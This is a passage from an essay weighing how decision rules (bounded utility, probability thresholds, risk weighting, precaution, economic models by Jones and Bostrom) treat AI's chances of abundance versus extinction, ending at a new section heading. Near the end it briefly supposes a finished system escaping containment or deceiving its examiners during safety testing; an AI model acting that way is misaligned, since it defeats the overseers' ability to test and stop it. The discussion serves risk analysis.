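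Their best objection to timidity involves events that nobody can affect. In a version with playing cards, someone draws a card from a pack of 52. You can choose a policy that creates a million happy lives if the card is a heart, or one that creates a thousand if it is the ace of spades. The first policy is plainly better, since it offers more lives with thirteen times the probability. Now suppose a distant planet will gain a thousand happy lives if the card is a heart, whatever you do. Across both planets, the first policy leads to 1,001,000 lives in 13 cases out of 52, and the second leads to 1,000 lives in 14 cases out of 52.

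The choice is now between a much larger payoff and a slightly higher probability. In at least one case of this kind, a timid theory implies that the first policy is not better, purely because of what might happen on another planet. Wilkinson similarly objects that the choice of which charity to support today shouldn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

Recklessness has strange results too. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and 2ⁿ happy lives result if that takes n flips. The expected number of lives is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on without end, although every possible prize is finite. A reckless person therefore ranks the game above any prize it could produce. Kosonen describes a way to exploit such a person, who starts with a version of the game in which every prize is one life larger. Whatever prize it produces, they will pay $100 to exchange it for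 an unplayed St Petersburg game. Foreseeing this, they will pay $50 in advance to rule out the exchange, though they could have kept their prize for free by declining every offer.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that such a person would in practice have to spend their time looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. An argument about AI that relied on fanaticism would therefore have to be weighed against every religion that promises eternal life.

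Eric Schwitzgebel declines to choose among the three faults. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he treats decision theory as a tool that people managed without for almost all of history and can set aside when it leads to paradox. That is a sensible response to the devil's tickets. But his approach needs some test of when decision theory has failed, or people on either side of the AI debate could set it aside whenever they disliked the answer. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) takes the middle position that rational people may differ, within limits, in how much weight they give to extreme risks.

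### Bounded utility

One timid approach is to set an upper and a lower limit on utility, the number that measures how good an outcome is for the purpose of choosing. People who take it still multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results.

Suppose the utility of a future containing N happy lives is

100 × N / (N + 10 billion).

If a decision rule caps the value of any outcome at 100 points, ten billion lives might score 50 and a trillion 99. The 10³⁸ simulated minds in Bostrom's calculation would then score less than one point more than a trillion lives. Raising the chance of the best possible future by one in a million would be worth at most 0.0001 points.

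A cap on the value of good outcomes weakens both arguments. It limits how much a utopia can count. It also limits the loss from extinction, because most of that loss in calculations like Bostrom's comes from happy lives that never begin. On the scale above, the loss can't exceed 100 points.

If the value of outcomes is capped, whether to gamble between utopia and extinction depends on how good things already are. Suppose extinction scores 0, utopia scores at most 100, and a future much like the present scores 80. Utopia would gain at most 20 points and extinction would lose 80, so the gamble is worthwhile only if utopia has more than an 80 percent chance. If a future like the present scores 50, a chance above 50 percent is enough. With no cap, a good enough utopia would justify the gamble however small its chance.

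Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the main drawback with a coin toss. In their example, ten billion extra years of happy life bring someone very close to the cap. This person can choose between two bets. The first gives ten billion extra years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. With a low enough cap, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

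A cap also doesn't eliminate every long shot. Suppose historians in a happy society report that people have always lived well, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the reports are true, the world is already near the cap, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An act that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, may then score higher. Kosonen adds that a very high cap can still lead to choices that seem fanatical.

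Lower limits on utility are harder to defend than upper ones. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, another year of suffering doesn't seem to get less bad after many such years. Someone could therefore accept an upper limit but no lower one. They would limit the weight they give to both abundance and extinction, but the possibility of astronomical amounts of suffering could still outweigh everything else.

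### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he says, situations such as the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will probably leave them needlessly poor and close to death.

Many people already ignore small chances, but they do it badly. Wilkinson cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. The feeling that a small chance can be ignored is therefore poor evidence that it should be ignored.

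Monton's rule also needs a definition of what counts as a single outcome. Ten more years of happy life could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If each way counts separately, the rule ignores all of them. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix they call *tail discounting*. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, people ignore the best 0.001 percent and the worst 0.001 percent of possible results, except to break ties.

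This version treats gains and losses alike, but a chance of 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold ranks no higher than a chance of one life just above it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who exclude small risks will also be indifferent between a small risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a much worse one. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either still leads to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences.

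Kosonen objects that such rules leave people open to *money pumps*, series of trades in which they pay for something they could have kept. This can happen when new information moves a probability across the threshold. Suppose you ignore probabilities below 1 in 2,000, and you hold a ticket that wins a fortune if a coin lands heads and a 1-in-1,500 draw then succeeds. The ticket's chance of winning is 1 in 3,000, so you will sell it for a penny. If the coin then lands heads, the chance rises to 1 in 1,500, and you will pay a great deal to buy the ticket back.

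Small risks can also add up. Suppose a wheel has 1,000 equal slots, all blank, and a player is offered a dollar for each slot that is marked "disaster". A player who ignores every 1-in-1,000 change will accept each time and finish with $1,000 and a certain disaster, which is worse than where they started. Tarsney (2024), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, uses a general argument of this kind to show that nobody can refuse fanatical trades in every situation without violating very plausible principles, including the principle that preferences shouldn't run in a circle.

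For AI, the effect of a threshold depends on which probability people compare with it. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 would still consider a 10 percent chance of abundance and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction. But they would ignore a one-in-a-million chance that their own contribution to a joint effort prevents extinction or brings about abundance. If everyone ignores their own contribution for this reason, the effort will never happen, so it makes more sense to apply the threshold to what a group or a government can change.

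According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that people can discount tiny probabilities and still hold that improving the far future should be a priority. She therefore doesn't think that thresholds settle the debate about the far future.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney has also proposed a rule that needs neither a cap nor a threshold. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. As Kosonen describes the proposal, people choose rationally as long as they never prefer a dominated option.

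On its own, this rule requires very little. It permits someone to save one life for certain rather than take a 99 percent chance of saving a billion, because the certain option gives a better chance of saving at least one. But people are also uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains, and that uncertainty can make a gamble dominant when it otherwise would not be.

A small version of Kosonen's example shows how. A safe option creates one happy life. A long shot has a 24 percent chance of creating five and otherwise creates none, for an average of 1.2. Neither option dominates the other. The example then adds a distant planet that has either no happy lives (24 percent chance) or one, two, three or four (19 percent each). The long shot succeeds exactly when that planet has none. The table gives the chance of reaching each total across both planets.

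| Total happy lives | With the safe option | With the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 76% | 81% |
| At least 3 | 57% | 62% |
| At least 4 | 38% | 43% |
| At least 5 | 19% | 24% |

The long shot is now at least as good at every level and better at four of them, so even a very cautious person has to choose it. More generally, given enough background uncertainty, an option with higher expected utility will dominate its rival. This happens less readily when the option's advantage depends on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome.

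This approach treats gains and losses alike, and it separates serious risks from Pascal's muggings fairly well. The background uncertainty is large because nobody knows how many civilisations the universe contains or how well they live. Someone who assigns a probability of several percent to either abundance or extinction will therefore often have to follow expected value. That requirement usually doesn't apply when the case depends on one chance in a quadrillion, though Kosonen notes that dominance can occasionally require a fanatical choice.

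Under this rule, how far people may avoid risk on Earth depends on their uncertainty about places they can't affect. This is the rule's main drawback, and the objection to timidity raises the same problem. When neither option dominates, the rule also doesn't determine which to choose.

### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates how much people value an outcome from how much risk they are willing to take to get it. For a gamble with a better result at probability p and a worse result otherwise, her formula is

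u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

Here u is utility and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p².

Suppose that carrying on as now is worth 100, a good future with AI is worth 200 and extinction is worth 0. If building AI succeeds with probability 0.7, its expected utility is 140, so someone who maximises expected utility goes ahead. The cautious person squares the probability of success, which gives it a weight of 0.49. The gamble is then worth 98, less than carrying on as now, so they decline. They would accept if the chance of success were 0.8, because 0.64 × 200 is 128.

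Caution gives a small chance of a worse result much more weight than an equal chance of a better one. With r(p) = p², a 1 percent chance of the better result gets a weight of 0.01 percent, while a 1 percent chance of the worse result gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent, which is 199 times as much. This caution therefore strengthens the downside argument, provided that extinction is much more likely if people build AI than if they don't. If halting AI left people more exposed to some other fatal danger, the same caution would favour building it. Someone who enjoys risk, with r(p) = √p, would overweight the small chance of utopia instead.

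Beckstead and Thomas point out that this approach prevents recklessness only if utility also has a cap. The cautious person treats a one-in-a-million chance as if it were one in a trillion, but a payoff a million times larger cancels the difference.

Caution sacrifices more expected value when people face many decisions. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value every time if they considered a long series of choices, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Monton says that people live only once and so can't rely on averages, but Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions and their results do average out. Both arguments work well for donations to charity but are much weaker for extinction, which would end the series and leave nobody to benefit from better luck later.

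### Shrinking extreme estimates

The rules so far take the estimates as given. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* that people should correct the estimates first. A rough calculation that a project will do a thousand times as much good as a typical one is weak evidence, and people should combine it with what they already know about projects in general.

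Assume that the true values of projects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread (standard deviation) 1. This is the *prior*, the belief someone holds before seeing the estimate. If the errors in the estimate also follow a bell curve, the corrected value is

estimate × prior spread² / (prior spread² + error²).

An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes

1,000 × 1 / (1 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001.

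An estimate of 1 with an error of 1 becomes 0.5, and an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes about 0.1. When the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a more extreme estimate counts for less. An estimate of −1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes about −0.001, so predicted benefits and harms shrink equally.

Nearly all of the shrinkage comes from the shape of the prior. On a bell curve with spread 1, a true value of 1,000 is so improbable that almost no evidence could make it believable. Some quantities, such as deaths in wars and returns on start-up companies, have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than a bell curve allows. The table shows how the results change when the prior is a Cauchy distribution, a standard fat-tailed curve, with half its values between −1 and 1.

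| Estimate | Error | Corrected value, bell-curve prior | Corrected value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | about 980 |

With the fat-tailed prior, the vague estimate still shrinks a lot, but the corrected value is nearly a thousand times larger than with the bell curve. The more precise estimate barely changes. Shrinkage can't settle the argument over comparison classes, because people who think AI belongs with the farming and industrial revolutions will choose a fat-tailed prior, and people who think it belongs with ordinary software will choose a thin-tailed one.

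A prior that is symmetrical around zero favours neither abundance nor extinction, but it does favour the third view, that AI will change little, because it pulls every estimate towards no effect. Anyone who uses it to argue against both extremes needs evidence for where the prior is centred and how wide it is.

James Smith and Robert Winkler gave another reason for shrinkage in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and an analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, and with ten projects it will average about 1.54. Someone who picks the project with the highest estimate should therefore expect disappointment, even though each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler recommended adjusting the estimates towards a prior before choosing.

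The curse also makes dangers look worse than they are. If a campaigner compares three harmless technologies and picks the one that looks worst, the estimate for that technology will average −0.85. An investor who searched many technologies for the largest benefit and a campaigner who searched for the largest threat could both have chosen AI partly because of errors in their estimates. The curse doesn't apply to someone who chose to study AI for reasons other than its extreme score.

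### Precaution and ruin

Precautionary rules focus on the worst that could happen. The simplest, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If building advanced AI could kill everyone and not building it couldn't, maximin forbids building it. The potential benefits get no weight, so this holds even if extinction has one chance in a quadrillion and abundance is otherwise certain.

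Few people would live by maximin, since they would have to refuse to cross a quiet road to collect a million pounds. The rule also gives no answer when both options could end in the same disaster. If humanity might die in an engineered plague without AI's help, then extinction is the worst outcome of stopping AI development as well as of continuing it.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted version of maximin, drawing on John Rawls's use of the rule in his theory of justice. Gardiner would apply it only when people know little or nothing about the probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes from the other options. He also required the dangers to be realistic, which rules out the mugger's magic powers.

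Extinction is clearly unacceptable, which meets one of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin. Another is that nobody can estimate the risk well, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such estimates help his case, though the two would not welcome this. The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about gains beyond what maximin would guarantee. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with life as it is, but a person dying of cancer would care a great deal about a cure.

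In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. If people must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, they can't release a new medicine, because it might poison someone, or withhold it, because patients might die. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Similarly, developing AI might cause disaster, and banning it might prevent cures. His objection is strong against a general demand for precaution but weaker against rules that cover only catastrophes, and he supported a narrow principle of that kind himself. Critics who use his objection against a catastrophe rule that would ban AI have to show that the ban also carries a realistic risk of catastrophe.

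In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argued that when an activity could cause global ruin, its promoters should have to prove it safe. They defined ruin as total and irreversible harm, and reserved this rule for dangers that could spread through the whole world. They thought genetically modified crops met this standard but nuclear power generally didn't, because a nuclear accident would cause mostly local damage.

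Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate. Someone who accepts a 1-in-1,000 risk of ruin a thousand times has a 63 percent chance of ruin, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. If each new generation of AI carried even a small risk of extinction, a long series of releases would be very dangerous.

But the argument depends on the risk being repeated, and humanity also faces repeated risks without AI. If other dangers carry a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction each year, humanity has the same 63 percent chance of dying out within a thousand years. A single gamble on AI with a 10 percent risk of extinction would be safer if success ended those dangers for good, but it would only add to the total risk if it left them in place.

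Maximin, Gardiner's version of it and the ruin rule all favour the downside argument by design, so their supporters need to justify treating losses and gains unequally. Gardiner, following Rawls, argues that once people are sure of an acceptable minimum, they care much less about further gains than about falling below it. Taleb and his co-authors argue that nobody recovers from ruin, while people who miss a gain can usually try again.

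The second reason is strong for humanity as a whole. If people delay AI for ten years and then find it safe, most of the future is still available. The reason is weaker for those who would die during the delay, since they can't try again. It also doesn't support a permanent ban, which could rule out a much better future as irreversibly as a disaster would. Someone who accepts the reasoning about ruin should therefore prefer restrictions that people can later lift.

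The table compares the rules by how they treat gains and losses of equal size and probability.

| Rule | Treats gains and losses alike? |
|---|---|
| Expected value without a cap | Yes |
| Bounded utility | Only if the present is equally far from the best and worst possible outcomes |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Yes, with the same threshold for both |
| Stochastic dominance | Yes |
| Risk-weighted utility | No, unless r(p) = p; caution gives losses more weight |
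| Shrinkage towards a prior | Yes, if the prior is symmetrical around zero |
| Maximin | No, it considers only the worst outcome |
| Gardiner's restricted maximin | No, when its conditions hold |
| Ruin rule of Taleb and co-authors | No, for harm that is global and irreversible |

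## Growth and extinction weighed in one model

Governments trade money against the risk of death whenever they decide how safe to make a road or a power station. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version 2024), uses the same method to weigh explosive growth against human extinction. Because both outcomes enter one formula, the model shows which assumptions lead someone to accept or refuse the gamble.

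### A single gamble on AI

Suppose a planner decides once whether to use advanced AI. Without it, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a probability δ that everyone dies immediately. Let U₀ be the value of the future without AI and U₁ its value if AI succeeds, with death counting as zero. The planner should go ahead if

(1 − δ) × U₁ > U₀,

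so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

To estimate U₀ and U₁, Jones needed to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. American agencies value the life of a typical 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. That is roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year, so Jones assigns a year of life today a value of 6.

With *logarithmic* utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, and a year in which people are k times richer scores 6 + ln k. Jones discounted later years by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and assumed that another 1 percent of people die each year. Under that combined 2 percent discount, growth at rate g adds g/0.02 to the score of an average year. Ordinary growth adds 1 and AI-driven growth adds 5, so

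δ* = 1 − (6 + 1)/(6 + 5) = 36%.

A planner with these values would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for faster growth.

The acceptable risk is much lower if utility flattens faster. Economists measure this curvature with γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, a year in which people are k times richer scores 7 − 1/k. Today still scores 6, but no amount of wealth can raise a year above 7. The average year scores 6.5 without AI and 6.83 with it, so the acceptable risk falls to 4.9 percent. Even infinite income would raise the limit only to 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 percent. The table gives Jones's results, including cases in which AI also halves the death rate.

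| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite income, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so these rows apply bounded utility to income. They weaken any argument for the upside that rests on wealth alone. Andreessen wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", but a planner with a γ of 3 would not accept a 3 percent risk of extinction even for infinite wealth.

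Jones explained the intuition in a talk for the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025). He said he doesn't need a fourth television, but he does need more days to enjoy living in the Bay Area. The limits he gave in the talk were lower than those in the paper, at about 2 percent when γ is 2 and 0.5 percent when γ is 3.

People who expect AI to change little can use the same formula. If AI permanently raised growth from 2 to 2.3 percent, a planner with a γ of 2 should accept an extinction risk of no more than about 0.5 percent. Smaller gains in growth justify less risk, though people who expect so little change usually also think the risk is close to zero.

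The model can't determine which value of γ is right. Economists often use values above 1, but Jones also says he rejected logarithmic utility for himself because he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Anyone who chooses γ this way has already judged the gamble, and the model's answer will reflect that judgment.

Someone who consumes half as much as the average American gains more from extra income, and when γ is 2 the formula gives that person a limit of 10 percent instead of 4.9 percent. Setting a single limit for all of humanity therefore obscures a conflict between rich and poor over how much risk to accept.

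In another version of the model, the planner chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year adds both growth and danger. The planner continues as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, that ratio is 10. A planner with logarithmic utility continues for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33 percent. When γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total risk of 4 percent.

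If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Real estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two, so a government can't use this version to decide whether to run the AI for decades or switch it off today.

### Why longer lives matter more than higher income

The right-hand columns of the table show how much the acceptable risk depends on medicine. When γ is 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Extra income can make a year only so good, but each extra year of life counts in full. As Jones puts it, longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units".

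Halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the combined discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth about a third more. Losing a quarter of that increased value would leave a planner no worse off, so longer life alone justifies a risk of about 25 percent. The strongest form of the upside argument is therefore about curing disease and ageing, as in Amodei's essay, and has little to do with abundance.

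It also assumes that death rates will halve. Faster growth doesn't guarantee this, and Jones calls the assumption very speculative. An AI that made people rich without extending their lives would justify only the small risks in the first column.

In this model, the effect of caring more about the future depends on whether AI extends lives. If it doesn't, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount on the future disappears, which agrees with the reasoning in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. But if AI halves the death rate, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent. In that example, AI lowers the combined discount from 0.55 percent to 0.05 percent, which makes the future about eleven times more valuable.

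Much of that result comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. When he instead fixes the number of births each year and doubles the lifespan, the limit is 50 percent, which is still high. But the 90 percent figure shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that lower mortality would make the population grow faster forever.

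The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but only the first could end humanity. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and would accept less risk of it.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The planner in the first paper can only accept the danger or refuse it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much would be worth spending to make it safer.

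If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his central case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Counting only the interests of people now alive, the best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

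Jones then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including extinction risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Giving future people as much weight as the present population raised the average to 18.4 percent.

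Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk, and the results depend heavily on that number. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the central case, the optimal amount under Jones's approximate formula would be zero. His more modest proposal is easier to defend. In the San Francisco talk, he suggested spending $100 billion a year, about 0.3 percent of American output, and guessed that current spending was perhaps $1 billion. He would raise the money with a large tax on AI chips, which would also slow development.

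If valuing a life at $10 million justifies spending large sums on AI safety, it also justifies spending large sums on medical research that AI could speed up. Supporters of either policy have to show what the spending would achieve.

### When to launch superintelligence

The 97 percent limit in Bostrom's 2026 paper follows from the same formula as Jones's limit, but with a much larger medical gain, which raises remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch.

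Each year before launch, 2.5 percent of people die and safety research lowers the risk of disaster by a fixed proportion. Suppose the risk is now 20 percent. Waiting a year lowers the chance of survival by about 2 percentage points, because 2.5 percent of the 80 percent who would have survived the launch die first. If research halves the risk each year, waiting adds 10 points and is clearly worthwhile. If research cuts the risk by a tenth, waiting adds about 2 points and is barely worthwhile. These are some of Bostrom's best waiting times.

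| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Even after waiting 9.4 years, the planner in that case launches with a risk of about 19 percent, because by then another year of research would save fewer people than would die during that year.

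Discounting matters more than the paper's summary suggests. If people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the one before, the 97 percent limit falls to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. With a starting risk of 50 percent and research that cuts it by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the advice is again to launch immediately.

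The acceptable risk also differs between people. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71 percent, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept at most 25 percent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours launching sooner.

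Häggström objects that Bostrom counts wellbeing when he should count what people want. He thinks most people would reject the whole idea if asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He adds that the paper never mentions consent, and he would require informed agreement from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a gamble. The objection about consent is strong because it doesn't depend on any of the numbers, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy.

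One commenter on Bostrom's paper criticized its focus on people now alive. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, yet it would count as only a small loss in a calculation limited to the welfare of existing people. Another commenter replied that people's behaviour shows limited concern for distant generations, and cited a survey in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Both could be right, since people may care enough about the far future to reject a 19 percent risk of ending it, but not enough to let it dominate every decision.

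Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse this moral stance all things considered, and that it might be one component of a more complex view. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it also means that quoting the 97 percent figure as a risk he recommends taking would misrepresent him.

### A test from the bond market

Investors have money at stake in the future, so the prices they pay may reflect what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a test based on this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, an argument they first published in 2023. They argued that abundance and extinction should both push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

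People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save either. Lenders must then offer higher rates to attract savings. In a standard model,

real interest rate = discount rate + γ × growth rate + yearly chance of extinction.

With a 1 percent discount rate and logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth and no extinction risk give an interest rate of 1 + 10 + 0 = 11 percent. Growth of 2 percent with an 8 percent yearly chance of extinction gives the same rate, 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 percent. A high interest rate therefore would not show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction. A low rate would suggest that they expected neither and believed AI would change little.

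Long-term real interest rates have been far below 11 percent. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2 percent in 2025, so investors clearly weren't treating either extreme as likely over the next decade.

The test is much weaker at detecting smaller probabilities. In the same model, ordinary growth gives a ten-year rate of 3 percent. A 10 percent chance of a decade of explosive growth raises it to about 3.6 percent, and a 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade raises it to about 4.1 percent. But the model's 3 percent is already one percentage point above the actual 2025 rate, so its ordinary error is about as large as the effect investigators would be looking for.

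Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided part of this problem by studying changes in rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examines American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

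Both extreme forecasts imply the opposite, but the evidence is limited. There were few major releases in those two years, and news about inflation and central banks also moves bond prices. Yields can also fall after a release that advances AI if investors had expected a bigger advance. The study also predates the faster progress of 2026.

Any test of this kind has other limits. Uncertainty about the future can lower rates by making people save more, and so can the fear of losing a job to AI if most of the gains go to a few owners. A trader who correctly foresees extinction also has almost no way to profit, because shorting bonds pays only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. Bond prices are therefore likely to be a poorer guide to extinction than to growth, since a trader who correctly foresees abundance can collect the profits.

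### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Taleb and his co-authors treat ruin differently from a missed gain because only ruin is irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that irreversibility matters even to someone who cares only about expected value. Their example was the development of a wild area that nobody could later restore. If better information is coming, preserving the area has extra value because it keeps the choice open.

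A two-period example shows how this works for AI. Suppose each period without advanced AI is worth 70 points, and each period with safe AI is worth 100. There is a 20 percent chance that the AI is fatal, which makes every period from then on worth 0. Building it now is worth

0.8 × (100 + 100) = 160,

and never building it is worth 140. Someone who considers only these two options will build. But suppose that waiting one period reveals whether the AI is safe. They can then build it if it is and refuse if it isn't, which is worth

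70 + (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 70) = 164.

Waiting is now the best choice, although the chance of disaster and the value of success are the same as before. If waiting provided no new information, delaying the launch would be worth only 150, so the information is worth 14 points. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who similarly find that delaying a transformative technology can be best if some of its harms are irreversible.

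The advantage of waiting depends on how good the resulting information is. Suppose a test always passes safe systems but catches only some of the fatal ones. Waiting is then better than building immediately only if the test catches more than 71 percent of the fatal systems, and a pause that produces no such test only delays the same risk.

The main reply is that the deaths Andreessen blames on delay are irreversible too. If the deaths in the first period take away 5 points on the scale above, waiting is worth 159 points, one fewer than building. Extinction is still the larger loss, because it would kill everyone and not only those who die during the delay. Irreversibility is therefore a much stronger reason for a short wait that brings useful evidence than for a long wait that might bring none.

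Waiting can also be dangerous. In the example, building immediately is better if there is more than about a 4 percent chance that a careless rival, a war or an engineered plague destroys everything before the second period. It is also better if there is more than a 17 percent chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent, because that would remove the option to build later, which waiting was supposed to preserve.

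Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous groups or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might make people unwilling to accept a later one that would do more good. These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate their probabilities, and the example shows that whether a pause is worthwhile depends on them.

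How large the background danger looks again depends on whose lives people count. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs a one-time risk from AI against other threats to humanity that accumulate during a delay. If those threats amount to 0.1 percent a year and safety research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, someone concerned only with humanity's survival should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1 percent. With the same rate of progress, the planner in Bostrom's model, which counts ordinary deaths, launches when the risk is about 19 percent. Binder was surprised that accepting a risk of a few percent could so easily be rational, and worried that selfish developers would accept even more.

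The two sides also disagree about where the information will come from. The example assumes that people learn by waiting, but they may learn more by building. Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest in the first months after a highly capable system exists, when researchers can examine the system itself. This leads him to recommend rapid development followed by a pause before full deployment. Adding safety tests to his model can lengthen the best wait, but it can also shorten it, because a system that keeps passing gives people a reason to launch sooner.

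His plan works only if developers can keep a finished system contained while they study it and are willing to stop if the tests go badly. If the system could escape or deceive its examiners, building it would already be the irreversible step, so developers would have to wait before finishing it.

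## The record of past predictions of abundance and of disaster

Calculating whether to hurry or wait requires probabilities, which for advanced AI come mostly from people's forecasts. People have made confident forecasts of abundance and of disaster since at least the 1950s, so many are now old enough to check.

### Thinking machines and cheap electricity

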